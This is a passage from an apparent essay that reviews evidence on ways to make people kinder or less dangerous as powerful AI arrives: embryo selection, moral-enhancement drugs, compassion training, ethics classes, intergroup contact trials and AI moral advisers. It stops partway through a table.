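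The gain parents could expect from choosing the embryo with the highest score depends on the number of embryos and on R², the share of the variation in a trait that the score explains across the population. The variance of scores among embryos from the same parents is about half that in the population, so their standard deviation is about √(R²/2), in units of the trait's standard deviation. The best of five embryos will on average score about 1.16 of these standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.54. Multiplying 1.16 or 1.54 by √(R²/2) gives the expected gain as an effect size.

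| Share of variation the score explains | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Suppose the score explains 1% of the variation in a kindness questionnaire with a standard deviation of 15 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos would raise the child's expected result by about 1.6 points. A brother conceived without selection could easily turn out kinder. The real gain would probably be smaller, because part of the score's association with kindness in the population reflects family background, which embryos of the same parents share. The variants may also influence other traits, so parents who selected for agreeableness might get a child less willing to stand up to a bully.

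Timing is an even greater obstacle to embryo selection. A child born in 2027 will turn 18 in 2045, long after powerful AI arrives if Amodei's shorter estimate is right. Embryo selection also has no effect on people already alive, including everyone who might misuse AI in the meantime.

### Why changing one disposition may upset others

The philosopher Joao Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, assumes that these technical problems will eventually be solved and asks what could still go wrong. He focuses on "deep moral enhancement", which changes fundamental moral traits beyond the normal range of human variation. A drug that made one person 10% more likely to cooperate might have few consequences, since people already vary by that much, but if much of humanity took it, the whole range would shift.

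Fabiano first argues that moral traits are unusually complex, meaning that even their shortest full description would be very long. Evolution built newer ways of thinking on top of older ones without removing them. Accidents such as migrations and storms determined which populations survived, and culture added its own accidents. He contrasts marriage customs, which have ranged from strict monogamy to polygamy, with the body, which has stayed stable enough for surgeons to transplant animal organs into people.

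He then argues that moral traits are fragile, meaning that someone who alters them is likely to get a result further from what she expected than if she had altered memory or muscle. In his view, nobody can say exactly how a change to moral traits will go wrong, but it can go wrong in more ways than a change to memory or muscle can.

Fabiano's main example is cooperation. Persson and Savulescu want nations and peoples to cooperate, but a drug would act on individuals. Fabiano cites research in which the groups that cooperate most internally tend to cooperate least with outsiders. The methods that build solidarity, such as stressing a common identity and punishing members who fail the group, also tend to escalate conflicts with other groups. He also cites a simulation of Stone Age life by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, in which cooperation and hostility to outsiders could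 evolve only together. A drug that made everyone more cooperative might therefore make the armies of two hostile countries more united.

Removing the favouritism directly might not work either. Fabiano reports that people who care little about group membership are mostly individualists, interested in their own gain, and that people who cooperate readily without favouring their own group are rare. But such people do exist, so the combination is possible. Fabiano also thinks it reasonable to assume that the two traits depend on the same parts of the brain, but the fact that they evolved together doesn't prove this. He has shown that a cooperation drug could backfire, though not that it would, so anyone testing one would have to study relations between groups as well as behaviour within them.

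He also worries that an enhancement could change a person's willingness to stop. He imagines Steve, who hates violence but sometimes feels violent impulses when he sees injustice. Steve takes a pill to become less aggressive. Now he finds violence even worse, so he takes another, and eventually he thinks no amount of happiness could justify a world that contains any violence. The original Steve would never have taken a pill that led him to favour human extinction. Limiting him to one dose may not help. A calmer Steve might care less about world poverty and refuse to reverse the change because his old outrage now seems to him too much like aggression.

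The story works only if the effects last or Steve keeps taking the pills. If a dose wears off by evening, his original values return and he can decide again. Fabiano thinks the risks of leaving human morality as it is are also extreme, and that deep moral enhancement would still be highly desirable if its designers kept different virtues in balance and preserved people's sense of who they are.

### Strengthening some capacities and not others

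The philosopher Nicholas Agar is much less optimistic. In *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015), he argues that biomedical attempts to significantly improve moral motivation will almost inevitably make people morally worse in some respects. He accepts that one can imagine a treatment that gives everybody the outlook of a committed environmentalist such as Rachel Carson, but he doubts that any real pill could directly produce better judgements.

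A pill could at most strengthen something that contributes to good judgement, such as sympathy. But Agar thinks good judgement comes from a balance between emotion and reasoning, and between motivation, insight and the ability to act. He calls the ordinary balance "moral normalcy". It is far from perfect, but people use it to test their moral theories, so those who lose it may be unable to notice that something has gone wrong.

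A drug could strengthen a quality that most people admire and still lead to worse decisions. For example, a family court judge might take a drug that doubles her sympathy but leaves her reasoning unchanged. Moved by a father weeping in front of her, she might give him custody even though school reports show that his daughter is afraid of him. Without the drug, she would have felt less and read the reports more carefully.

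Defenders of moral enhancement can reply that parents and schools also risk strengthening some capacities more than others. A child may learn to obey but never to question, or to pity animals but not to keep promises. Nobody concludes that parents should stop teaching morals, so the mere possibility of imbalance cannot be a decisive objection to drugs.

The comparison with upbringing is fair up to a point. Upbringing is slow, and a child whose mother overemphasizes obedience will meet teachers and friends who influence her in other ways. Families also make different mistakes, which partly cancel out across a society. A drug taken by millions of people would push them all the same way at once. Agar's objection is therefore stronger against the mass programme Persson and Savulescu have in mind than against a small, supervised treatment for a man whose temper is already far out of balance.

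### What a drug would have to show

A drug could reduce catastrophic risk only if its effects lasted. Kosfeld and colleagues tested their student participants within a couple of hours of a single dose, but an attacker may spend months preparing and need only one day to act. A daily tablet gives little protection against someone who can choose not to take it. An implant or a long-acting injection might solve that problem, but it raises the question of whether the person consented.

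The drug would also have to change what people do when they don't think anyone is watching. Players in an anonymous trust game know that researchers will record their choices, and they risk only a few francs. Criminal records are a better measure, even though they miss crimes that nobody reports. Suppose 20% of men released after a violent offence commit another within two years, and a drug cuts this to 15%. Researchers would need about 900 men in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas Kosfeld and colleagues had 29 investors in each group of their trust game.

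Finally, the drug would have to work in the people who pose the danger. Trials that recruit healthy students and exclude anyone with a psychiatric illness cannot establish this. Trials on violent offenders would be more informative, but a drug that stopped a man from starting bar fights might have no effect on one who calmly plans a massacre. Researchers could not run a trial on future mass killers, because they are too rare and nobody knows who they are. They would have to rely on evidence from related groups, such as people leaving violent extremist movements, and check how the drug changed the way participants treated those they had been taught to hate.

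Lasting effects would also make Fabiano's warning more serious. A treatment strong enough to restrain an attacker for years could leave a harmless person with an unbalanced conscience for just as long, and that person might no longer want it corrected. Before offering the treatment widely, researchers would have to follow the first patients for years and ask them, their families and their rivals whether the patients had become better people.

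## Compassion training and ethics teaching

Habits taught in a course can last after it ends, whereas a drug works only while it stays in the body. Researchers have tested two main ways of teaching people to be better. In compassion training, people practise feeling concern for others, usually through meditation. In ethics teaching, they think through a moral argument and decide for themselves what to do about it.

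### Nine months in the ReSource Project

Most meditation courses mix several exercises, so nobody can tell which one caused any change in the participants. The ReSource Project, which ran in Germany from 2013 to 2016, taught the exercises separately. *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018) describes the project's effects on 332 adults aged 20 to 55.

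The training had three 13-week modules. Each module began with a three-day retreat, followed by weekly two-hour classes and daily home exercises with recorded guidance. Teachers introduced nothing new in the last five weeks, when the researchers ran their tests.

In the attention module, participants focused on their breathing or moved their attention slowly through the body. In the compassion module, they called up warm feelings for someone they loved, then themselves, a neutral person and finally someone they found difficult, repeating phrases such as "May you be happy". They also worked in pairs, where one partner described a recent difficult moment and one they were grateful for while the other listened without commenting. In the perspective-taking module, participants observed their own thoughts without judging them. They also retold recent events from the viewpoint of one part of their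 personality, such as an "inner clown" describing a job interview, and a partner had to work out which part was speaking.

Eighty people trained in attention, then compassion, then perspective-taking. Another 81 also began with attention but trained in perspective-taking before compassion. A third group of 81 had only the three months of compassion training, and 90 people took the same tests without any training.

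The researchers combined several tasks to measure generosity. Participants could share money with a stranger, donate part of €50 to charity, or help another player through a computer maze at some disadvantage to themselves. Other games measured whether they would pay to punish someone who shared money unfairly, and in questionnaires they rated how helpful and caring they were. The table shows each module's effect size compared with no training.

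| Module | Generous behaviour | Paying to punish unfairness | Describing oneself as caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | No clear effect | No clear effect | 0.27 |
| Compassion | 0.30 | No clear effect | 0.40 |
| Perspective-taking | No clear effect | No clear effect | 0.36 |

Only compassion training clearly made people more generous. Its effect size was 0.30, which means a randomly chosen trainee would improve more than a randomly chosen untrained person about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the training did nothing.

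The attention module makes this result more convincing. It had the same retreats and weekly classes, so it should also have made people more generous if friendly company were enough. However, the main analysis compared each module with no training, not with the other modules. A clear result for one module and unclear results for two others are weaker evidence than a direct comparison showing a difference between them.

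The questionnaire results suggest that asking participants how they have changed may be an unreliable way to evaluate such courses. After three months of attention training, people described themselves as more caring, though their behaviour had not clearly changed. Across all the training, how much more caring people said they had become was almost unrelated to how much more generous they became in the tasks (a correlation of −0.02). Böckler and colleagues could not rule out that participants were partly giving answers that made them look good.

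Participants became less willing to pay to punish unfairness over the months, whether or not they received training. Compassion training therefore seems to have strengthened altruism without strengthening the sense of justice or obviously weakening it. The people whose generosity grew most tended to show the smallest drop in willingness to punish.

### Shorter courses and weaker comparisons

In 2013, Helen Weng and her colleagues published a trial of a much shorter course. According to *Compassion As an Intervention to Attune to Universal Suffering*, participants spent two weeks training themselves to wish family, friends and difficult people well, and then behaved more altruistically. This change was associated with altered activity in brain regions including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in self-control.

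The value of such a result depends heavily on what the comparison group did. *Visual Attention to Suffering After Compassion Training Is Associated With Decreased Amygdala Responses* (Weng, Lapate and colleagues, 2018) reports further eye-tracking and brain-imaging data from the same trial. The trial's comparison group spent the two weeks on reappraisal training, which teaches people to reinterpret upsetting events so that the events hurt less. This is a demanding comparison, because both groups practised something and had reason to expect a benefit.

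Many trials use a waiting list as the control instead. Suppose two women volunteer for a compassion course. One spends eight weeks with an enthusiastic teacher who tells her she is becoming more compassionate, while the other waits at home. If a questionnaire asks both whether they feel compassion for strangers, the first woman may give a higher score even if she treats strangers exactly as before, because she expects to have changed, likes her teacher, and knows which answer the course was meant to produce.

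Teding van Berkhout and Malouff (2016), in *The Efficacy of Empathy Training*, pooled 18 randomised trials with 1,018 participants and found an average effect of 0.63. They lowered this to 0.51 after estimating how many trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Participants included students, health professionals and patients, according to *empathy training in health care*.

This effect is larger than the 0.30 from the ReSource Project, but the two figures measure different things, and people who become more empathetic do not necessarily become more generous. The pooled trials were also small, averaging 57 people each. A trial needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. A much smaller trial will usually get a clear result only if the true effect is large or luck exaggerates it. If journals prefer clear results, the published average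 will therefore be too high.

In *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018) examined 22 randomised trials of meditation in healthy adults and rated 61% as methodologically weak and none as strong. The researchers in one trial called a result that favoured meditation marginally significant, then on the next page called an unfavourable result with the same p-value non-significant.

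Sixteen of the trials reported enough data to combine, and the overall effect size was about 0.5. Compassion and empathy improved, but aggression and prejudice did not clearly change. This is discouraging for public safety, because people who feel more compassionate may be just as likely to hit someone. The improvement in compassion is also less relevant than it sounds, because a common measure was a self-compassion questionnaire, and people can learn to forgive their own mistakes without becoming kinder to others.

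Kreplin and colleagues also report that compassion rose only in studies where the meditation teacher was a co-author, and only when meditators were compared with people on a waiting list. The second claim is too strong, because the estimated effect was almost identical, though much less certain, when the comparison group did some other activity. The difference between co-authors and other teachers could also be due to chance. Their criticism of the trials' quality is more persuasive than their explanation of when meditation works.

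Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021) used a better comparison in *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*. They compared a four-week smartphone course with a placebo that they told participants was compassion-enhancing oxytocin, so both groups had reason to expect a change. But the trial divided only 57 people among three groups, too few to reliably detect an effect like the one in the ReSource Project.

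### An hour on the ethics of meat

Ethics teaching relies on argument instead of repeated practice. Until recently there was little evidence that it changed anyone's conduct. Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed the direct evidence in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* and found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect but were too limited to settle the question.

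The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel then ran a trial with two colleagues, reported in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020). They divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page argument against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a film that included footage of factory farms. The other did the same kind of work on charitable giving. Cokelet and Singer predicted that the first group would buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable difference.

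The team obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, this fell to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% among the others. The researchers found only one student who seemed to have become a vegetarian, so the fall came mainly from many students eating slightly less meat.

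The researchers also sent students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and 18 students in each group used it to buy a meal without meat. Students used only a third of the vouchers, so this test could easily have missed a small effect. The argument against luxuries may have backfired, because students who read it were less inclined than the others to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries.

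In the first experiment, every teaching assistant who led the discussions of meat was a vegetarian, so students might have been copying someone they liked. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore repeated it with mostly non-vegetarian assistants and showed the film in only about half the classes. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases among students who took the courses, but stayed roughly constant among those who did not. The fall was similar whether or not the assistant was a vegetarian, but smaller and less certain among students who did not see the film. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught, so they could not establish how much the film added.

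Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a trial by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2020), in which economics students heard a talk about meat's effects on the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. The same team later tracked purchases for longer and reported a more lasting reduction, so it remains unclear how quickly such effects fade.

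These modest changes could matter a great deal for harms that billions of people contribute to. Schwitzgebel and colleagues estimate that if everyone in the United States ate 3% less meat, farmers would raise and kill 256 million fewer land animals a year. But meat is a favourable test for ethics teaching, because most philosophers who write about it agree that eating less factory-farmed meat is better, and a student can act on that view by choosing a different lunch. A chief executive has much more to lose by acting on a good argument for delaying a dangerous product.

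### Why ethicists seem no better than anyone else

If moral reasoning reliably improved conduct, professional ethicists should behave unusually well. In a series of studies, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared them with other professors on charitable giving, blood and organ donation, replies to students' emails, littering, missing library books and how often they contacted their mothers. They also checked which philosophers had joined the Nazi party in 1930s Germany. Overall, ethicists behaved no better than the other professors. Philosophy professors were much more likely than others to say that eating meat was wrong, but reported eating it about as often.

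These comparisons do not prove that studying ethics has no effect. Ethicists were not assigned to the subject at random, and they might have behaved worse without it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that philosophers may make whatever changes they are going to make as students and then settle into their habits. They also suggest that people copy much of their behavior from those around them. Giving up bacon can seem normal in a class where several students do it, but an ethicist who has lunch with physicists every day may keep eating what the physicists eat.

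The studies are evidence against the idea that learning more about ethics steadily makes people better. If it did, decades of study should have had a visible effect. A single class may work mainly by drawing attention to something students already half believed, in which case more classes on the same subject would add little.

### Who would take the course

Kreplin and colleagues quote a saying, attributed online to the Dalai Lama, that teaching every eight-year-old to meditate would end violence within a generation. Their review covered only trials on adults, so it cannot test that claim directly, but the effects they found are far too small to make it plausible.

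The ReSource volunteers also spent about 70 hours on classes and home practice during three months of compassion training, in addition to the retreat. Fewer than 8% of participants dropped out, but the researchers had screened them first and told them how demanding the training would be. The review *Spreading positive change* acknowledges that nine months of training in person is unrealistic for many people. It describes online courses as more promising, since these also seem to increase helpful behaviour. Sentas, Malouff and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of teaching empathy online*, tested an online course that used videos, quizzes and practice with feedback to teach people to recognise, share and respond to others' emotions.

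Even in-person classes might be affordable. If a full-time teacher can take 100 people at a time through a three-month course, and so 400 a year, a country could train fifty million adults in ten years with 12,500 teachers. It would need many more teachers if the benefits faded and people had to repeat the course. The main ReSource tests took place while participants were still practising, so they measured effects during the training, not years afterwards. The group that took compassion second and perspective-taking third showed no clear rise in generosity over its nine months as a whole, which is a reason to doubt that the gain lasts.

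Persuading people to attend would be harder. Ethics classes have an advantage here because the students in Riverside had not chosen to study meat and could not tell in advance which topic their group would discuss. Schools could reach almost everyone in the same way. Meditation is harder to impose, since a pupil can sit quietly with his eyes closed without meditating.

A small average effect from training could greatly reduce the number of extremely dangerous people if the training worked on them too. Suppose that willingness to harm others follows a bell curve and that only the most extreme one person in a million would misuse a technology in a given year. If training moved everyone towards kindness by 0.3 standard deviations, only about one person in 4.6 million would still pass that threshold. With a million users, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would fall from 63% to about 20%.

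That calculation assumes that the training changes the most dangerous people as much as everyone else, which none of these trials tested. If only half of the most dangerous people took the course, the risk would be about 46%. If none of them took it, the risk would still be 63%, no matter how much kinder everyone else became.

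## Contact and conversation between groups

People who hate a neighbouring group are unlikely to sign up for a course in compassion, but they may want to learn to use a computer or play in a football league. The organisers can then give some of the other places to members of the neighbouring group. Researchers have tried such mixed classes and leagues in places with recent sectarian killings. If the approach works, it could make people more accepting of difference even if they never set out to become kinder.

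### Allport's conditions

The idea that contact between groups reduces prejudice is usually traced to *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), by the psychologist Gordon Allport. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) says that Allport drew on studies suggesting that desegregated housing and workplaces had made Americans less prejudiced against black people. His contact hypothesis holds that meeting members of another group in person reduces prejudice if both sides have equal status in the situation, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. For example, tenants of two religions meet all four conditions when they repair their shared roof together with the landlord's approval. Allport wrote "the more contact the more trouble" about casual contact, such as that between tenants who only pass each other on the stairs,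 which does not meet these conditions.

In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies with about 250,000 participants. They concluded that contact reduces prejudice, that it helps even without Allport's conditions, and that the benefit extends to the other group as a whole. But only 5% of the studies were experiments, and most were surveys. People who already like Muslims are more likely to have Muslim friends, so friendship and tolerance would be correlated in a survey even if the friendships changed nothing.

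Paluck, Green and Green therefore kept only studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began. They found 27 such studies among hundreds. Contact had a favourable effect in 24 of the 27 comparisons they could analyse, and the average effect size was 0.39.

Larger studies found smaller effects, however, which again suggests that some disappointing results went unpublished. Paluck, Green and Green extended this trend to a study of unlimited size and predicted an effect of about zero, with a plausible range from −0.46 to 0.43. Three of the studies had pre-analysis plans, which commit researchers to a method of analysis before they see the results. The average effect in those three was 0.016, compared with 0.45 in the rest.

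Three studies are too few to reject the hypothesis. The other gaps in the evidence are just as serious for anyone hoping to prevent violence. None of the studies of racial or ethnic contact included people over 25, and none of the 27 studies varied Allport's conditions to test whether they matter. Contact seemed to work best against prejudice towards disabled people, which may have little in common with hatred between communities that have killed each other's members.

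### Football teams in Iraq

In June 2014 the armed group ISIS captured Mosul and drove about 100,000 Christians into Iraqi Kurdistan. Many believed their Muslim neighbours had helped ISIS. For *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) recruited 42 amateur Christian teams in two cities for two-month soccer leagues. Every team had to take three extra players, and a random draw decided whether they were Muslims or fellow Christians. ISIS had displaced the Muslim players too, so nobody had to play alongside a suspected collaborator.

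The leagues met Allport's conditions about as well as any ordinary activity could. Teammates needed each other to win, the same rules applied to everyone, and local Christian leaders had endorsed the project.

Christians with Muslim teammates changed how they treated Muslims within football. They were 26 percentage points more likely than other Christians to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to accept a place on a mixed team the next season. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims at least once a week. This was partly because they kept the same teammates, but 15% of the mixed teams had also recruited Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood.

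Mousa then looked for changes off the pitch. She invited the players and their families to a mixed dinner with traditional dancing. She also gave each player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, which is now mostly Muslim, and let him choose whether his $1 survey payment went to a Christian organisation or a neutral charity. The Christians from mixed teams did not behave detectably differently on any of these tests. They were no more comfortable having Muslim neighbours, and they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as before. But they agreed more with statements about national unity, by 0.43 standard deviations, mainly because more of them thought Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions were arbitrary.

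Players had to do more in the tests involving strangers, so the results don't establish that tolerance stopped at strangers. They could vote for a Muslim goalkeeper without effort or risk, but visiting the restaurant meant driving 40 minutes to a city they had reason to fear. Mousa acknowledges this difference. She also found some sign of tolerance towards strangers among players on mixed teams that reached the final. If that result holds up, contact may need to go exceptionally well before it changes how people treat strangers, and organisers can't guarantee that it will.

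### Computer classes in Nigeria

Kaduna, in northern Nigeria, has had repeated riots between Christians and Muslims, and the two communities now live on opposite sides of a river. Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, drew a random sample of 849 men aged 18 to 25 from poor neighbourhoods with a history of violence. They invited 549 of them to a free computer course and used the other 300 as a comparison group. About a third of the students went into classes of a single religion and the rest into mixed classes. The students worked in pairs for sixteen weeks, with one laptop per pair. The teachers never mentioned peace or prejudice, and nobody told the students the study's real purpose.

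This design comes closer than most to reaching the people likely to riot. The men had not volunteered for a peace programme, and most rioters are of their age and sex. Of those invited, 84% came to at least one class, and they attended about three-quarters of the sessions on average. Most said they got to know their partners very well.

The course did not reduce prejudice. Students in mixed classes were as likely as those in single-religion classes to call the other group fanatical or ungrateful, and they reported no more empathy for it. But Scacco and Warren also had each man divide 100 naira, about 50 US cents, between himself and another participant. They told him only the other man's first name, which in Kaduna reveals religion, and whether the two were classmates. The table shows the average amount the men gave.

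| Where the men spent the sixteen weeks | Naira given to their own religion | Naira given to the other religion |
|---|---|---|
| No course | 25.7 | 23.8 |
| Single-religion class | 31.6 | 26.2 |
| Mixed class | 29.9 | 28.3 |

Men in mixed classes favoured their own religion by less than 2 naira, and men in single-religion classes by more than 5. Men who took no course favoured their own religion by about 2. Mixing therefore prevented the extra favouritism that developed in single-religion classes, but did not make students fairer than they would have been without a course. Both kinds of class made students more generous to both religions.

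The change only partly carried over to strangers. When Scacco and Warren left out classmates, mixed classes still seemed to cut favouritism by about half, but chance could explain the difference. Among Christians, the reduction remained large and clear. In another game, a man could earn 10 naira for each of another player's 50-naira notes he destroyed, much as a rioter gains a little by doing a lot of damage. Mixed classes somewhat reduced discrimination in that game overall, but not towards strangers.

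### Why the benefit rarely spreads

Two experiments could easily be unusual. In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, Lowe (2025) looked for every contact trial that researchers had publicly registered in advance and counted only the outcomes they had named as most important, which makes it much harder for disappointing results to be left out. He found results for 41 trials in 23 countries, with 39,623 participants. Contact improved relations by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, about a quarter of the effect that compassion training had on generosity in the ReSource Project.

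Trials of in-person contact that met all four of Allport's conditions had, if anything, slightly smaller effects than other trials. Norwegian soldiers who shared a room with members of an ethnic minority for eight weeks thought better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. In Afghanistan, a training programme that gave local people more than 300 hours with migrants had no effect on how they treated or regarded migrants.

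Allport's conditions for contact between groups seem to help when researchers vary them within a single trial. Lowe assigned Indian men of different castes to cricket teams. Men became friendlier towards other castes after playing alongside them, but not after playing against them. In a factory in West Bengal, Hindu workers' attitudes to Muslims tended to improve only where the work required close coordination, even though mixing the teams slowed that work down. The conditions probably make contact better but are not enough on their own.

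The most common failure is that goodwill towards the people participants meet does not extend to the rest of their group. Within the same trials, effects on attitudes and behaviour towards the other group as a whole were 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people participants had met. A Christian who befriends one Muslim may decide that this friend is not like other Muslims. Meeting many Muslims briefly might prevent that. In one trial that Lowe helped to run, Hindus who worked with a different Muslim each day revised their beliefs about Muslims in general, while those who worked with the same Muslim for six days formed stronger ties with him. Neither arrangement changed how participants behaved towards Muslims in general.

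An effect of 0.08 standard deviations could still be worth having where contact costs almost nothing, such as when a school changes its seating plan. It would do less for public safety. In the earlier example of a million users, lowering everyone's willingness to harm others by that much would reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe from 63% to about 49%. Even that reduction assumes that prejudice and willingness to attack are the same thing, and that contact affects the most hostile people as much as everyone else. Lowe also estimates that roughly a quarter of future programmes would do harm.

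Online contact had larger effects than in-person contact, by about 0.25 standard deviations. Nearly all of the online trials involved short conversations, mostly by text, between supporters of rival political parties. People may feel less anxious when typing to an opponent, or they may guess more easily which answers the researchers want. A trial that randomly assigned people to meet online or in person would settle the question, but nobody has run one yet.

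### Ten minutes on a doorstep

In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published a trial of a more direct method. Canvassers in Miami talked with voters at their doors for about ten minutes about transgender people. The canvassers asked voters what they thought and did not argue with or judge the answers. They then invited voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether that experience helped them understand what transgender people go through. For comparison, other voters talked about recycling.

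According to Lowe, the conversations increased tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, several times the average effect of contact, and the change was still visible three months later. Kalla and Broockman followed up in 2020 with three more trials, on attitudes to transgender people and to immigrants living in America without permission. The effects were again positive, but about half as large. In one trial, canvassers who used arguments alone had no detectable effect, while those who also exchanged personal stories without judging changed attitudes for at least four months.

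Some of the canvassers were transgender or immigrants, which allowed Lowe to separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of contact with a member of the group. Meeting a transgender canvasser improved attitudes a little at first, but otherwise the canvasser's identity made no positive difference, and meeting an immigrant canvasser slightly worsened attitudes. What voters were led to think about affected their attitudes much more than the canvasser's identity did.

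The method takes little enough labor to use widely. If each canvasser completes ten conversations a day on 200 days a year, 2,500 canvassers could reach fifty million adults in ten years. That is a fifth of the number of teachers that a three-month compassion course would need. But the method only reaches people who open the door and keep talking, and the trials measured what people said in surveys, not how they treated anyone.

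Virtual reality can also be used to produce a similar shift in perspective. In an experiment that Fernanda Herrera and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2018, some participants experienced a simulation of losing their jobs and homes, while others read about the same events and imagined them. Both groups reported similar empathy for homeless people over the next eight weeks, but more of those who had used the headset signed a petition for affordable housing. A 2021 review led by Alison Jane Martingano concluded that virtual reality increases emotional empathy but not perspective-taking, and works no better than cheaper exercises such as reading. Bloom would want nearly the opposite effect, because he considers emotional empathy a poor guide to moral decisions.

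These exercises resemble many of the treatments tested in research on prejudice. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019 and found that 76% tested only brief, undemanding treatments whose long-term effects remain unclear. The most common approach asks participants to think about what is going on in another person's mind. Studies with fewer participants again tended to report larger effects, and Paluck and colleagues note that even the most ambitious experiments often achieved little.

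### What people think their neighbours expect

All these methods try to change what a person privately thinks or feels, but a radio drama in Rwanda seems to have worked differently. Extremists had used radio to incite the genocide of 1994. A decade later, a Rwandan station began broadcasting a soap opera about two communities in conflict, with messages about prejudice, violence and trauma. In 2009, Elizabeth Levy Paluck published a year-long trial of the drama, in which some communities gathered to listen to it and others to a soap opera about health.

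The drama changed listeners' idea of what other people did and approved of, on matters such as marriage between groups, trust and speaking up against the majority, but it did little to change their own beliefs. It also changed their behaviour. When the researchers gave each community a cassette player and a set of tapes, listeners to the reconciliation drama were more inclined to manage them together, while listeners to the health drama tended to hand them to a local leader.

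How people treat other groups can depend on what they think their neighbours will do. A man may dislike his daughter's choice of husband but attend the wedding because he thinks the whole village will be there. When people are wrong about their neighbours, correcting them may do more good than an hour of meditation. Lowe describes a case from Chennai, India, where people were 32% less likely to choose a transgender worker to deliver their groceries. After discussing the choice with two neighbours, they no longer discriminated. They met no transgender people in these discussions, but they heard their neighbours speak up for transgender workers.

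In Kaduna, by contrast, time spent only with one's own group increased favouritism. The difference may depend on what the group approves of, or at least talks about. Norms are therefore a risky tool, because the same mechanism that helped transgender workers in Chennai would spread hatred in a neighbourhood where the loudest people preach it.

*How contact can promote societal change amid conflict* (Grady, Wolfe and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to change whole communities in a part of Nigeria where farmers and herders were killing each other over land. As Lowe recounts, ten communities took part for eighteen months. Mixed committees spent about $27,000 in each community on projects such as boreholes, held public forums and received help with mediation. Compared with five communities outside the programme, residents felt safer and thought better of the other side, and more herders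 came to the farmers' markets. Most residents had not attended any of the activities, so Grady and colleagues think the visible cooperation changed what people regarded as normal. Because the study covered only fifteen communities and the programme combined so many elements, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the contact and how much from the money.

### Easier than changing feelings?

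Results from Rwanda and Nigeria suggest that it may be easier to change what people do, and what they think others expect of them, than what they feel. That would help the proposal, since peace does not require shared feeling. But the wider evidence does not show that behaviour is generally easier to change. In the trials that measured both, Lowe found that observed behaviour and decisions about real money moved almost a tenth of a standard deviation less than answers to questionnaires. Participants may have given the answers they thought researchers wanted. In Iraq, too, the players' abstract beliefs about national unity changed while their behaviour away from football did not.

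Contact affects how people treat those they know more reliably than how they treat strangers, so it looks more useful for easing rivalry over AI than for preventing mass attacks. A few dozen officials and executives could in principle work together for years on a shared task, and each would need to deal fairly with people he had met. No trial has tested contact on people with that much at stake. Someone who releases a virus kills mostly strangers, and he can prepare alone, where his neighbours' expectations have little influence on him. Norms might still affect him indirectly if they made his relatives more willing to report him or his admirers less willing to call him a hero.

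## AI systems as moral advisers

An AI moral adviser could be available whenever someone has a decision to make, and for very little money, whereas a canvasser's ten-minute conversation takes place when the canvasser calls. If it worked, it could reach hundreds of millions of people without the need to train teachers or canvassers. Its designers disagree about whether it should apply a person's existing values, question them, or push the person towards better ones.

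One decision can illustrate all the designs. Anna, an engineer, finds on Wednesday that a product her company is about to launch has failed a safety test. Her manager Tom, a close friend, has promised the board a launch date and asks her to leave the result out of Friday's report.

### Applying the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, observe that people often fail to meet their own standards. Someone who cares about recycling, for example, may throw her cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of. They propose software that would work much like a restaurant app, gathering facts, sorting them by the user's criteria and returning a ranked list, except that some of the criteria would be moral. A user who couldn't state her principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the software would work out rules from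 her answers. She could also pick a ready-made version, such as one programmed with the help of Catholic experts.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz, 2016) details a calculation that Savulescu and Hannah Maslen had already outlined. The user gives each value on a list a weight between 0 and 1. The software estimates how far each option upholds or compromises each value, on a scale from 1 to −1, and multiplies these scores by the weights. Suppose Anna gives not harming others a weight of 1 and close relationships a weight of 0.5, while a colleague in the same position gives them 0.2 and 1. The scores below are invented.

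| Option | Not harming others | Close relationships | Total for Anna | Total for her colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the failed test on Friday | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.40 | −0.64 |
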